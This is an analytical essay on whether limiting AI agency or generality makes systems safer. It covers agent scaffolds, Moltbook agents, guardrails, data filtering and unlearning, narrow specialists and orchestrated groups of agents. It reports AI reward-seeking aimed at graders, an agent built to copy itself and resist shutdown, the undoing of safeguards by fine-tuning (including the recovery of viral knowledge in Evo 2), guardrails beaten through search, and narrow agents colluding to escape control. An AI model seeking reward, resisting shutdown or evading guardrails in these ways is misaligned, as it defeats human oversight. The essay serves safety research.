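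*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the underlying problem, which is that an agent works from its own earlier outputs, so small errors accumulate. If a task takes 50 steps and a single bad step ruins it, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish about 8% of such tasks (0.95⁵⁰), and one that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish about 61%. Real agents can notice and repair mistakes, so these figures are too low, but they show how a moderate improvement in the model can make a nearly useless agent useful, even if the loop around it doesn't change.

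The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that models completed under 5% of hour-long software tasks in late 2023 and over 40% in 2025.

Better scaffolds seem to explain little of this. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared two commercial scaffolds with the evaluation group's own general-purpose ones. It measured the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. ReAct, one of METR's scaffolds, does little more than repeat a basic loop of taking an action and looking at the result. Anthropic's Claude Code beat it in 50.7% of statistical resamples, about what chance would give. OpenAI's Codex beat METR's more elaborate scaffold in only 14.5%. Each comparison used one model on software tasks.

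The choice of scaffold can matter a good deal on other tasks. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models in three scaffolds on questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. The largest gap between the best and worst scaffold was 28 percentage points, for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions. That figure excludes runs spoiled by a software fault, and counting them as failures halves the gap to 14 points. The gap for GPT-5.5 was only 6 points. The simplest scaffold also had different tools from the other two, which may account for some of the difference. Starace cites an earlier result in which Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 33% of a set of real programming problems when little effort went into drawing out its abilities, and 62.2% when a lot did.

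The effort is modest. According to Starace, one evaluation group spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two models. A user can also pay for a longer run. AISI found that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) improved performance on software tasks by about 25%, with no change to the model.

None of these figures shows how well Scientist AI would perform in a loop. They compare different loops around recent models that developers had already trained to carry out multi-step tasks. GPT-4 in 2023 is a closer match because it had much less of that training, and its failures are some evidence that a predictor without it makes a poor agent. But GPT-4 was also a much weaker predictor than today's models, and it is unclear how much that contributed to its failures.

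### Rewarding the model for success

Reward training is reinforcement learning on whole tasks. The model attempts each task inside a loop, and software scores the attempt. This gives the model practice at choosing actions, using tools and recovering from errors, but consequence-invariant training rules out this kind of scoring as a training signal.

Reward training also spreads the model's tendencies across billions of numbers, which nobody can read the way an inspector can read a scaffold to find its goal. The o3 experiment by Højmark and colleagues suggests that these tendencies may include aiming at the marks themselves. A Predictor trained this way might still be called a Predictor and answer ordinary questions as accurately as before, but the argument that it has no goals would no longer hold.

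The growth in agents' abilities gives a rough idea of how much reward training can add. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a February 2026 estimate that the length of cyber tasks models could complete unaided had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded that trend. Reward training became a standard part of building agents over the same period, but models also became larger and better informed, so these figures show the combined effect and set only a loose upper limit on reward training's contribution. If METR's result holds more widely, most of the gain came from changes to the models.

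### Adding tools until the product is an agent

A question-answering product can become an agent gradually, without any single addition making it one. ChatGPT began in 2022 as a text-only chatbot, and OpenAI later added web search, code execution, memory and the ability to operate a browser. Each addition made the product more useful, and a reviewer who looked only at the latest one could reasonably have approved it. A developer of Scientist AI could end up with an agent in the same way, without retraining the Predictor or ever deciding to build one.

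The last step in turning a language model into an agent can be as small as adding a timer. *Form Without Function* (2026) describes three parts of OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to tools on a user's own computer: a gateway that manages connections and runs tools, a set of written skills, and a "heartbeat", a timer that by default starts the agent every 30 minutes to work through a checklist. Without the timer, the model would act only when it received a request.

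Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that opened in January 2026, relied on this timer. Users installed a skill that had their agent download instructions from Moltbook's server at regular intervals and follow them. Anyone who edited that file could redirect thousands of agents at once, without changing the models or accessing the users' computers.

### Agents released on purpose

*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) presents evidence that people were behind most of the seemingly autonomous behavior of Moltbook's agents, which founded a religion, debated their own consciousness and published manifestos against humanity. An agent run by a timer posts at regular intervals, and a person who prompts it by hand breaks that rhythm. Among 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% posted regularly enough to look autonomous, 54.8% looked human-influenced and the rest were unclear. None of the six viral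 episodes that Li traced began with a clearly autonomous agent. A security failure also revealed that about 17,000 human accounts were behind the 1.5 million agents the site claimed.

Timing is indirect evidence, since regular posting shows that a timer was running but not who chose the subject. The method gained some support from a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. The accounts with irregular timing came back first, as expected if people were already paying attention to them.

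*Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a similar lack of independence in OpenClaw agents. The agents had timers but very rarely used them to act on their own. They usually asked their owners for detailed instructions, including one agent whose owner had told it to act autonomously. Faulty timers partly explain this in the first few days, but the researchers saw no increase in initiative after fixing them.

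Conway Research built Automaton, an open-source agent meant to earn the money for its own computing and to copy itself. COAI Research's *Position*, a critical analysis, quotes the project's tagline, "If it cannot pay, it stops existing." Automaton's builders wrote self-preservation into the specification, whereas the usual worry is that it will emerge as a side effect of some other goal.

According to Qu and colleagues, such an agent would last only if its expected income covered its costs and, to survive attempts at removal, it started new copies faster than people shut them down. Digital wallets, rented servers and models that can be paid for with cryptocurrency already exist, so the harder part is earning enough. One agent made about $200 in a week from more than 2,000 blog posts. In a 2025 test on real freelance projects, leading agents completed about 2.5% of them to a professional standard,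 though agents have improved a lot since then.

These projects ran on models whose developers had already trained them to act, so they do not directly test a limit on agency. They do show that some people will deliberately remove human supervision, out of curiosity or for profit, and publish the code. A limit that depends on users' cooperation would not stop them.

### Hosted access, guardrails and withheld weights

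A developer can keep the model on its own servers and let users send it questions. It can refuse dangerous requests, close accounts and look for signs of a loop. The work on Moltbook suggests that automated use leaves traces, but the method could not clearly classify almost 30% of accounts, even on a site where people had little reason to hide. A scientist who sends thousands of related questions might also look much like an agent. Because the Predictor has no memory between questions, the developer would have to connect them itself, possibly across several accounts.

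The guardrail could also check every step of a loop, though this should work better against a request for a weapon design than against one harmless-looking step in a long plan. Bengio and colleagues require the guardrail to be at least as capable as any agent it checks. To limit harm that builds up over many steps, they suggest dividing the limit on total risk among the individual answers. An agent also needs a safe default action for when the guardrail rejects a step, because stopping halfway through a task can itself do harm.

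A loop tests the guardrail much harder than separate questions do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the guardrail wrongly passes one harmful plan in 1,000 and that its errors are independent. If the software tries 1,000 harmful plans because each looks effective, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. The case for the 2026 safety bound relies on the Predictor's errors seldom combining to favor the same harmful plan. A search for effective plans can find the cases where they do, even though none of the errors is intentional.

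Both of these defences depend on keeping the weights secret. The guardrail is separate software, so anyone with a copy of the model can run the model without it, or train the model with rewards for success. Secrecy does not completely prevent reward training, since an outsider could in principle train a different model using the Predictor's answers as the reward.

Secrecy may also help only briefly. AISI found that two recent models with public weights, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Someone who wants an agent can use one of these models instead of Scientist AI, so getting around Scientist AI's limit matters mainly if that would produce a better agent than those already available.

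None of these measures restrains the developer, who controls the servers, the guardrail and the weights. Bengio and colleagues accept that technical measures alone cannot deal with misuse or with people turning the system into an agent, and also call for legislation, legal incentives and international treaties.

### Does a better predictor make a better agent?

In the shop example, better forecasts lead to better choices because the software chooses by forecast. Some evidence from current models points the same way. According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can do*, newer models gain disproportionately from larger computing budgets. On the harder questions, the strongest Claude model gained the most from a structured scaffold, although Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold.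 This pattern did not hold across companies, since the gap between scaffolds was small for GPT-5.5.

A Predictor would probably also be a clumsy agent. It rates only the plans suggested to it, so it would miss a good plan that nobody suggests. It has had no practice at recovering from its own mistakes. Each step may also require many queries, and even more if the system samples explanations for each answer, so the agent would be slow and expensive to run.

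A Predictor in a loop would probably do worse than a reward-trained agent with the same knowledge at routine computer work, where practice counts for a lot. It might come much closer on problems where the hard part is foreseeing what an action will cause, such as planning a research programme or a political campaign. Nobody has tested this, because the Predictor does not yet exist. If this is right, limiting agency protects least in long-range planning, where a capable agent could also do the most harm.

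## Building a system that is capable in one field only

Narrow competence is appealing because if a model lacks the knowledge that a dangerous agent would need, it matters much less who gives it tools or a goal. For example, a program that can only calculate how beams bend cannot plan a political campaign, even if someone builds a clever agent loop around it.

Some researchers want to build a system that is capable in one field and weak everywhere else. Others want a general model that lacks knowledge of one dangerous subject, such as a chatbot that knows law, cookery and physics but very little about how viruses spread. Most of the experiments test the second approach. They provide good evidence on how long the removal of a subject lasts, but much less on whether anyone can build a useful system that is narrow overall.

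| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on one field | Data from that field only | A specialist that never had other abilities | Some narrow skills are hard to learn from narrow data |
| Distillation | A general model and examples from one field | A smaller model with some of the general model's skill | Somebody has to build the general model first |
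| Data filtering | Wide-ranging data without the chosen subject | A general model that never learned the subject | A user can supply the missing facts |
| Unlearning | A finished general model and examples of the subject | A general model that no longer shows the knowledge | A little further training brings it back |
| Localisation | Wide-ranging data, with labels on the chosen subject | A general model that keeps the subject in a removable part | Some of the knowledge may sit elsewhere in the model |

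### Specialists trained from scratch

The most direct method is to train a model only on data from its own field. In *Monotropic Artificial Intelligence*, Leitão Filho, Barros Filho and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 37.5 million parameters on one engineering problem, Timoshenko beam analysis, a standard way to calculate how a loaded beam deforms. The training data came from physics simulations rather than the web. Every output had the right structure. The model's perplexity, a measure of how uncertain it is about the next token, was 1.08, which means it gave the correct token a probability of about 93% on average. These figures show that the model learned the form of its task well, but they don't directly measure how often its final answers are right.

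Leitão Filho and colleagues cite AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and GraphCast, which forecasts the weather, as precedents. *GENERator* (2025) describes another, a genetics model trained only on the DNA of eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. It reports strong results in that domain without extreme size or cost. Its developers left out bacteria and viruses for biological reasons, not for safety. They suggest modelling viruses together with their hosts as a promising next step, so a model that is narrow for reasons other than safety may later be broadened.

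Leitão Filho and colleagues argue that a specialist should beat a generalist of the same size in the specialist's own field, and that its advantage should grow as the field gets narrower. They note that this assumes the fields are largely independent. That assumption looks wrong for many useful skills. In experiments on an artificial task, *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025) found that networks sometimes needed a wide range of data to learn a narrow skill that built on simpler ones. The wider data included the simpler skills separately, which gave the network a kind of curriculum and made learning much faster.

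A rough calculation shows why a curriculum can help so much. Suppose a skill combines two simpler ones, and a learner has to find the right method for each among 1,000 candidates. If the data rewards only the finished combination, a blind search has a million pairs to try. If the data also includes exercises for each simpler skill, the search has only 2,000 candidates to try. Neural networks do not search blindly, so the real gap is smaller, but a curriculum helps them for the same reason.

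Many jobs depend on other skills in this way. A model that reviews contracts has to be trained to handle ordinary language and arithmetic, and to use at least a rough picture of how businesses work and what each side wants. A model that can do all this is already fairly general. Beam analysis avoids the problem because a simulator can produce any number of examples that need no outside knowledge. Training from scratch is therefore most promising in fields that are formal or have their own kind of data, and least promising for work that people do mainly in words.

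A specialist system should also recognise when a question is outside its field, because a model with no knowledge of medicine can still answer a medical question wrongly. Leitão Filho and colleagues include this ability in their definition, but concede that it takes extra engineering and that research on it is still under way.

### Extracting a specialist from a generalist

Distillation transfers only part of what a general model has learned to another model. Usually, developers train a large "teacher" and then train a smaller "student" on its outputs. *On Accelerating Edge AI* (2025), a survey of methods for small devices, reports that making a general-purpose student often costs too much, but that a carefully chosen set of examples from one field can transfer the relevant skills. It also notes that students can become worse at following users' intentions.

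A narrow model distilled from a general one may be harmless enough to give to anyone, but its developer still has to guard the general model.

Pruning also starts from a general model, but deletes the parts that the wanted skill does not use. *On the creation of narrow AI* found that skills are often not confined to removable components, so a cut can damage the wanted skill or leave unwanted ones behind. Pruning methods could still outperform distillation. The researchers also tried an extra training penalty that pushes the wanted skill into a known set of components while the model unlearns its other skills.

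### Why unlearning wears off

Companies mostly want general models, so much of the research tries to remove a single subject and leave everything else intact. Doing this after training takes the least compute. In circuit breaking, researchers add small trainable adjustments at several layers of a finished model. They train the model's internal activity to stay the same on harmless text. On text about the unwanted subject, they push that activity at right angles to its original direction, which is meant to scramble the information before later layers can use it. In latent adversarial training, software disturbs the internal activity to provoke the unwanted behaviour, and researchers train the model to avoid that behaviour despite the disturbance.

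The usual way to undo such methods is fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on new examples. The number of steps (rounds of adjustment) that a safeguard survives is a rough measure of its strength. According to *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, an essay on models with public weights, refusal training fails within a few steps, while a method designed to resist fine-tuning withstands hundreds of steps on a model with 8 billion parameters. The essay adds that if an attacker has an AI system to help with the engineering, resistance mostly amounts to increasing the resources the attacker needs.

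In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned their models on Wikipedia text unrelated to the biology that circuit breaking was meant to remove, and the models' knowledge of that biology quickly returned. The Wikipedia text can hardly have taught it to them, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights. A company that fine-tuned such a model on its own documents might undo the safeguard by accident.

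### Deep Ignorance: leaving the subject out from the start

O'Brien and colleagues mainly tested a different approach, data filtering, which removes dangerous material from the training data. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one on the unfiltered collection and the others on the same collection after filters had removed material related to biological threats.

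The filtering used a list of keywords that another language model had compiled from 24,453 scientific documents. Documents containing fewer than two of the keywords, more than 90% of the total, were kept. In the two-stage version, a small classifier then examined the rest and put back those it classified as harmless. The classifier used about 0.8% as much computing power as training the model did. The strictest filter skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more keywords, which was 8.42% of documents in the main training phase and 9.36% in a shorter final phase.

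O'Brien and colleagues measured the models' knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on topics close to biological weapons but harmless in themselves. A model can score 46% without knowing the subject by always picking the longest of the four answers, whereas random guessing would score 25%. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also built a harder version in which the model rates each option separately, without seeing the others.

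On the harder version, the filtered models scored at about the level of chance. On ordinary multiple choice, where a low score was also the aim, they scored lower than the unfiltered model but higher than models with circuit breaking. They showed no overall loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading, which included 53 subjects outside biology.

They then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models for about 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of text about the subject. The models substantially resisted relearning it throughout, more than ten times as much as models treated with earlier methods after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text had undone circuit breaking but had no effect on the filtered models.

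How reassuring this is depends on what an attacker lacks. The longest attack took about 17 hours on two specialised processors and used 305 million tokens, roughly one for every 1,800 in the original training. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this is not a large amount and that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands more. They think an attacker is more likely to lack good data than computing power. Making the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000, and truly dangerous material should be harder to assemble. They leave open how much the quality of that material matters.

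Filtering failed as a safeguard when the prompt supplied the missing facts. The researchers generated 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and put the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models answered well, as the unfiltered model did, because they could still read a scientific text and reason from it. Adding circuit breaking made the models worse at using the abstracts, so the two methods complement each other, but no combination withstood fine-tuning followed by a prompt that contained the answer.

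O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right paper could read it without the model's help, which limits the damage. That seems right for a single fact, but it is less reassuring for a long project, where a capable filtered model with a search tool could find dozens of papers and work out how they fit together. The same weakness can be useful in a hosted model, because the developer could give only approved scientists access to a database of the missing material.

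The experiment tested one size of model on one subject, using multiple-choice questions. The models were weaker than other open models of their size, and the researchers had not trained them to follow instructions. Teaching false facts about the subject did not reliably help, and it often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because even false biology gave them enough familiarity to guess better.

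Some evidence suggests that filtering training text can limit what a model knows but not how it tends to behave. When other researchers filtered out toxic or generally harmful text, their models sometimes became easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise facts come from a small share of documents, so a filter can catch them, whereas a tendency such as rudeness or eagerness to comply does not depend on any particular document. If they are right, filtering is a poor way to limit agency, because people pursue goals in almost everything they write and no keyword list could remove that. The designers of Scientist AI would rewrite the training text instead of deleting parts of it.

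The same reasoning suggests that a filter can remove virology from training data more easily than persuasion. Virology has its own vocabulary and journals, whereas persuasion, which matters more for loss of control, appears in novels, advertisements, letters and court reports. A filter strict enough to remove persuasion would also remove much of the text from which a model learns to use language.

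### Keeping a subject in a removable part

A model still learns from any document that the filter misses. Localisation is meant to cope better with such mistakes. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues developed an early version in *Gradient Routing* (2024). Their method blocks some of the changes that each training example would make to the network's weights, so that examples on a chosen subject affect only a chosen region, which researchers can later delete. The abilities ended up in the intended region even when the researchers applied the method to only part of the relevant data, probably because once a region handles a subject well, the network also uses it for unlabelled examples.

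*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a stricter version with two rules:

- When the model trains on the dangerous subject, only the removable weights may change.
- When it trains on anything else, the software temporarily sets the removable weights to zero, so the rest of the model learns to work without them.

At the end of training, the developer permanently sets the removable weights to zero. Gradient routing, the earlier method, interrupted the training signal as it passed back through the network, which disturbed the other weights and still let some information about the subject reach them. The newer method differs mainly in that it lets the signal pass and freezes the weights that should not learn from it.

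Both methods have to be in place while the model is learning. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) instead describes a way to move knowledge within an existing model. It uses a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many sub-networks called experts and a router that picks a few of them for each token. The developer sets some experts aside for the hazardous subject. Text on that subject trains only those experts, while general text trains only the original ones, and the router cannot choose the hazardous experts for general text. The design relies on the original experts gradually losing the hazardous knowledge they started with, because their training no longer reinforces it.

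In this design, the layers that all the experts share stay frozen during the move, so anything they have already learned about the subject probably stays in them. The design also gives no protection until someone removes the part that holds the dangerous knowledge. A developer who keeps a complete copy for trusted customers has to guard it, and a thief who took it would find that knowledge in a labelled part of the model. Even after the part is removed, the model is still general and can presumably use the missing facts if a user supplies them, as the models in *Deep Ignorance* did.

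In principle, a developer could reverse the procedure by putting one useful field in the removable part, then keeping that part and discarding the rest. That would make the whole system narrow. But the kept part would also need grammar, arithmetic and common sense, which are much of what makes a model general.

### Genome models with missing viruses

Evo 2 is a public model that learns patterns in DNA much as a language model learns patterns in text. Its developers excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, including humans, from the training data to avoid spreading the ability to design human pathogens.

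In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) tested how far fine-tuning could undo this omission. They fine-tuned one copy of the 7-billion-parameter version on the genomes of 110 human-infecting viruses and, as a control, another copy on viruses that infect only bacteria. They then tested whether the models could predict the sequences of 12 human viruses absent from their training data, and whether they could identify which mutations help the virus behind COVID-19 evade antibodies. No version had been trained on that virus either.

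| Model | Median perplexity on the 12 unseen viruses (lower is better) | Score for recognising immune escape (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| Evo 2 without further training | 3.83 | About 0.5 |
| Evo 2 fine-tuned on viruses of bacteria | 3.73 | About 0.5 |
| Evo 2 fine-tuned on human-infecting viruses | 3.55 | 0.59 |
| EVEscape, a tool built for the immune-escape task | Not tested | 0.8 |

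The fine-tuned model recovered only a little of the ability. On the unseen viruses, the difference between the two fine-tuned copies was not statistically significant, and 0.59 is not far above guessing. Black and colleagues had to shorten the stretches of DNA that the model could process, so a better-equipped attacker might recover more. They tested prediction but not whether the model could design anything.

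The narrowest system performed best on the sensitive task in the last row of the table. A specialist system is unlikely to escape human control, but it can still be harmful if its one field is dangerous.

*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) reports a more serious weakness. Evo 2's internal activity contained useful signals about viruses before any fine-tuning. With a linear probe, a very simple statistical tool that reads this activity, the researchers could predict the effects of mutations and how harmful a virus is about as well as with a model trained on unfiltered data. In a separate test, they fine-tuned Evo 2 on relatives of a missing virus type, and the model soon generalised to that type. According to Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, this took 50 steps and less than an hour on one processor.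 The abstract of *Best Practices*, as Scale Labs publishes it, describes rapid recovery only "in some cases".

Fifty steps and 10,000 steps are very different results for what looks like the same safeguard. The numbers are not directly comparable, because the models, data and measures of success differ, but there is a plausible reason for a real gap. The questions in *Deep Ignorance* are largely about specific facts, and a model that wasn't trained on a fact usually can't work it out. Evo 2 learned general regularities of genomes from millions of other sequences, and viruses share many of those regularities. If this explains the gap, filtering should protect best where knowledge consists of separate facts and worst where a model can infer what was removed from related material. More capable models should be better at such inference, though nobody has yet shown how quickly the protection fades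 as models grow.

GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* concludes that filtering a public biological model slows or deters attackers but does not stop them. The protection also depends on who else has the data. In Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), Jassi Pannu, who worked on the study with 110 viruses, argues that legitimate researchers should have access to sensitive data but opposes posting it anonymously. Such a rule would protect filtered models by controlling the data rather than the models themselves.

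Removing one subject from a general model is therefore much easier to reverse than training a model in only one field. Restoring the missing virology means teaching one subject to a model that can already read, reason and write code, while turning the beam model into a general assistant would mean teaching it nearly everything. Starting with a public general model would take less effort. A specialist trained from scratch probably resists circumvention better than anything else in this field, unless somebody combines it with other systems that supply what it lacks.

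### How varied training can favour reward-seeking

Plans to limit agency and plans to limit generality both assume that a developer can reduce one without changing the other. Recent work on reinforcement learning gives some reason to doubt this. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) studied how a model's traits change during such training, including traits that the reward does not target. They arrived at the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes the average value of a trait. In the equation's simplest form, a trait spreads if the individuals that have it tend to leave more offspring, whether or not the trait is the cause. For a language model, answers replace individuals and reward replaces offspring. The equation's estimates closely tracked how traits changed in the models they trained.

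Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, sets out a related framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, training on a wider variety of environments (each a kind of task together with its grader) favours strategies that work in all of them, such as seeking reward.

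An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose that one answer in ten reflects a general habit of working out what the grader rewards, and that this habit earns 20% more reward in every environment. One answer in ten also uses a trick that earns 50% more, but only in one environment. The habit and the trick occur independently, and an answer with both earns 80% more in that environment (1.2 × 1.5 = 1.8). Each round of training makes answers more or less common in proportion to their reward, and what the model learns about the habit carries over to every environment.

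| Ten rounds of training | Share of answers with the general habit | Share of answers with the local trick, in its own environment |
|---|---|---|
| All in the trick's own environment | 41% | 86% |
| One in each of ten environments | 41% | 14% |

The trick is a better strategy than the habit where it works, but a system in varied training practices the trick in only a tenth of the rounds and the habit in every round.

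*Physics of RL*, an earlier post with a similar approach, models this with simple mathematics. Let p be the probability that an AI system reasons about reward on a given attempt. If it earns S on average when it does so and L when it relies on task-specific skills, its expected reward is p × S + (1 − p) × L. Training raises p when S is larger than L, and both S and L improve with practice. In simulations with up to 10,000 environments, reward-seeking took over once there were enough environments, and it needed more of them when it was rarer at the start. This result assumes that reward-seeking begins with an advantage and transfers between environments at least as well as task-specific skills do. The post calls several of the model's simplifications unrealistic and says they need testing on real language models.

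Direct evidence is mixed. Højmark and colleagues suspected that training on outcomes was the main cause of the reward-seeking they measured in o3, because following the grader works under almost any reward. But one run of one model can't show whether the variety of training was responsible. In December 2026, vigji tried to repeat the measurement on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*). This was a single researcher's course project, so it does not overturn the o3 result, but it suggests that reinforcement learning does not always produce the effect. The amount, kind or variety of training might explain the difference.

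If van der Weij and colleagues are right, it matters a great deal how a system becomes general. A developer who makes an agent general by rewarding it on thousands of kinds of tasks may also be strengthening a goal that nobody chose, and could not easily remove that goal afterwards while keeping the breadth. Scientist AI would become general without any such reward, so this particular pressure would be absent, and the system could still be general without being an agent.

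The prediction is mildly encouraging for narrow systems. Rewarding a system in only one field removes the variety that gives a general habit like reward-seeking its advantage. Some risk remains, because in the simple model reward-seeking can win even in a single environment if it starts well ahead or improves faster. The risk also depends on what the system has already learned. A beam model trained from scratch has no concept of a grader to reason about, but a general language model that a company fine-tunes for one job has read a great deal about graders, tests and rewards. Leaving virology out of its training data would not change that.

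## How narrow systems can add up to a general one

A language model trained only on beam analysis can't design a bridge. But suppose an engineering firm connects it to separate models for analyzing soil, estimating costs and drafting contracts, with software to pass work between them. Together they might well design a bridge, although each model is as narrow as before. Limiting the generality of each system would not stop anyone from combining them this way, and some researchers think AI should be built like this.

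### Comprehensive AI Services and open agencies

The engineer Eric Drexler set out the idea at length in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) as Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), a large collection of AI systems that each do a bounded task with limited time and resources. A translation service, for example, translates a text and then stops. Together the services would cover nearly everything people want done, including scientific research and long-term planning. If no existing service could do a task, another service would develop one that could.

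Drexler considers this safer than a single general agent. If developers optimise a system for one task and penalise it for using computing power on anything else, it should lose abilities it doesn't need. Developers can also control what information passes between services, even if they cannot interpret what happens inside each one. They can also have some services criticise the work of others.

Many CAIS services would have broad competence but a narrow task. A good translator, for example, needs knowledge of sport, history and chemistry. Drexler sees no harm in that as long as the task stays bounded.

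Drexler's later "open agency" proposal moves further from limiting generality. It divides agency among roles like those in a large construction project. Several models propose plans, others criticise and compare them, separate systems carry out the chosen plan in small steps within a budget, and others monitor the results. In a recent essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he leaves the choice between plans to people, with AI systems as advisers. A large and arbitrarily capable model could fill any of the other roles, so the proposal doesn't limit generality.

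### Whether the services behave as one agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler describes a broad, integrated and extensible set of services as general artificial intelligence, but he denies that it has to be a single agent. He argues that there is no standard way to add up the goals of several agents, so systems that each pursue a goal consistently need not pursue any goal as a group. Services can compete for the same task, and a user who distrusts one can use another. A service that works as a fixed function cannot negotiate with the others or adapt to their plans. He concedes that people could combine services into a fully general agent, and that agent-like behaviour might also emerge by accident.

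In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), the researcher Richard Ngo doubts that complex tasks split neatly into parts. While writing about Drexler's ideas, he had to keep an overall impression of them in mind and revise it as he went, and he could not see how to divide that work between one service that understands the ideas and another that writes about them. A company that insists on parts people can understand may lose to one that trains a single system on the whole task.

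Ngo also expects people to drop out of the process. Once a chief executive cannot improve on one service's advice or another's execution of it, the company has little reason to keep the executive. The services may then merge into one system with an open-ended goal such as maximising shareholder value. Even if they stay separate, something has to combine them for each new task, which takes a broad understanding of the world and the ability to carry out long plans. If this overseer has a goal of its own, it can use all the other services to pursue it.

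Ngo guessed that Drexler would want the overseer to consist of bounded services too, and the open agency model does split its work into separate roles. People may well be able to build the overseer that way, but nothing about the individual services requires it. In the earlier shop example, the goal was in the line of code that picked the largest number, and a similar line could pick between services. Drexler's argument shows that a group of services need not be one agent, but whether a particular group is one depends on how people build the part that coordinates it.

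### Where generality sits when an orchestrator runs specialists

*An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (Belova, Kansal and colleagues, 2026) describes that coordinating part in more detail. It proposes "societies" of small language models, each with domain-specific superintelligence, meaning that it is better than people in one field. The main aims are lower energy use and better reasoning, with safety as a further benefit.

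Another small model, the orchestrator, receives the user's request, splits it into parts and sends each part to a specialist. For a patient with diabetic kidney disease, it might use specialists in diabetes, kidneys, hearts, drugs and clinical guidelines. It also has to plan the order in which they run, because the drug specialist may need the diagnosis and the state of the kidneys first. The specialists can query one another, and a final stage checks their answers for consistency and compares them with outside standards such as clinical guidelines.

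The orchestrator needs little expert knowledge but must be quite general. Belova and colleagues call it "general-purpose" in their introduction, and later describe one trained on a whole domain such as medicine. Either way, it has to work out which fields a problem involves and how the answers depend on one another. A model might do this well across many fields yet fail an expert exam in each. If an inspector tested it on its own, it could look like a weak general model that posed no danger.

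Much of the group's breadth comes from combinations. Fifty specialists can form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three. A fifty-first adds one field, but also 50 pairs and 1,225 groups of three. Most of these combinations would be useless, but an inspector who approves the new specialist by itself sees only the one field. Belova and colleagues present easy expansion as an advantage, since the orchestrator only has to learn when and how to use the new specialist. They expect such a society to approach the breadth of AGI as it grows.

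A general system might also form without anyone designing it. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind call this possibility "patchwork AGI". They give the example of a financial report for which one agent searches for news and company filings, another extracts the figures, another runs code to analyse them, and an orchestrator writes the summary. Agents might also find and hire one another through shared communication protocols, without an orchestrator. A better orchestrator could suddenly make the whole network general, and people might not notice at first.

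*Role differentiation as ignition of a collective information engine* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a theoretical analysis of agent populations. Better routing or clearer communication can set off coordination across a whole system without changing any agent, so tests of individual agents would miss the change. The analysis also suggests that agent quality matters, since crude agents can sustain the roles of coder and reviewer but not an organisation. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) suggests that groups of agents could have abilities far beyond those of their members combined, but this concerns agents that are already general.

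This is still mostly prediction. Many of today's multi-agent systems consist of general language models in different roles, so their successes are little evidence of what truly narrow models could do together. Regardless of those successes, a rule that no system may perform well in more than one field would allow each specialist and probably the orchestrator, so it would not restrict the system they form together.

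A rule that limits the whole network would have to apply to the group of agents or to the connections between them. Tomašev and colleagues suggest tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents can solve. They would also keep markets of agents separate from the open internet and have people check payments, code and messages before these affect the outside world. Such checks limit what the agents may do, so much of the safety of a network of narrow agents would depend on limits to agency.

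### Collusion between narrow agents

Bengio and colleagues worry that narrow agents could collude, cooperating towards an end their operators did not intend. A marketing agent, a security-testing agent and a logistics agent might each have one of the skills a system would need to escape control: persuasion, hacking and long-term planning. To collude, they would need a way to communicate, something they all stood to gain, and enough understanding of one another to recognise the opportunity. A chess engine has none of these, but an agent built from a general language model and merely confined to marketing could have all three.

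Drexler thinks designers can prevent collusion by choosing the right conditions.

| Condition | Makes collusion easier | Makes collusion harder |
|---|---|---|
| Number of systems that must take part | Few | Many |
| Effect of one system refusing | The plan still works | The plan fails |
| Backgrounds and aims | Similar | Different or opposed |
| Decisions | Repeated, and visible to the others | Made once, and mostly hidden |
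| Knowledge of the situation | Shared | Not shared |

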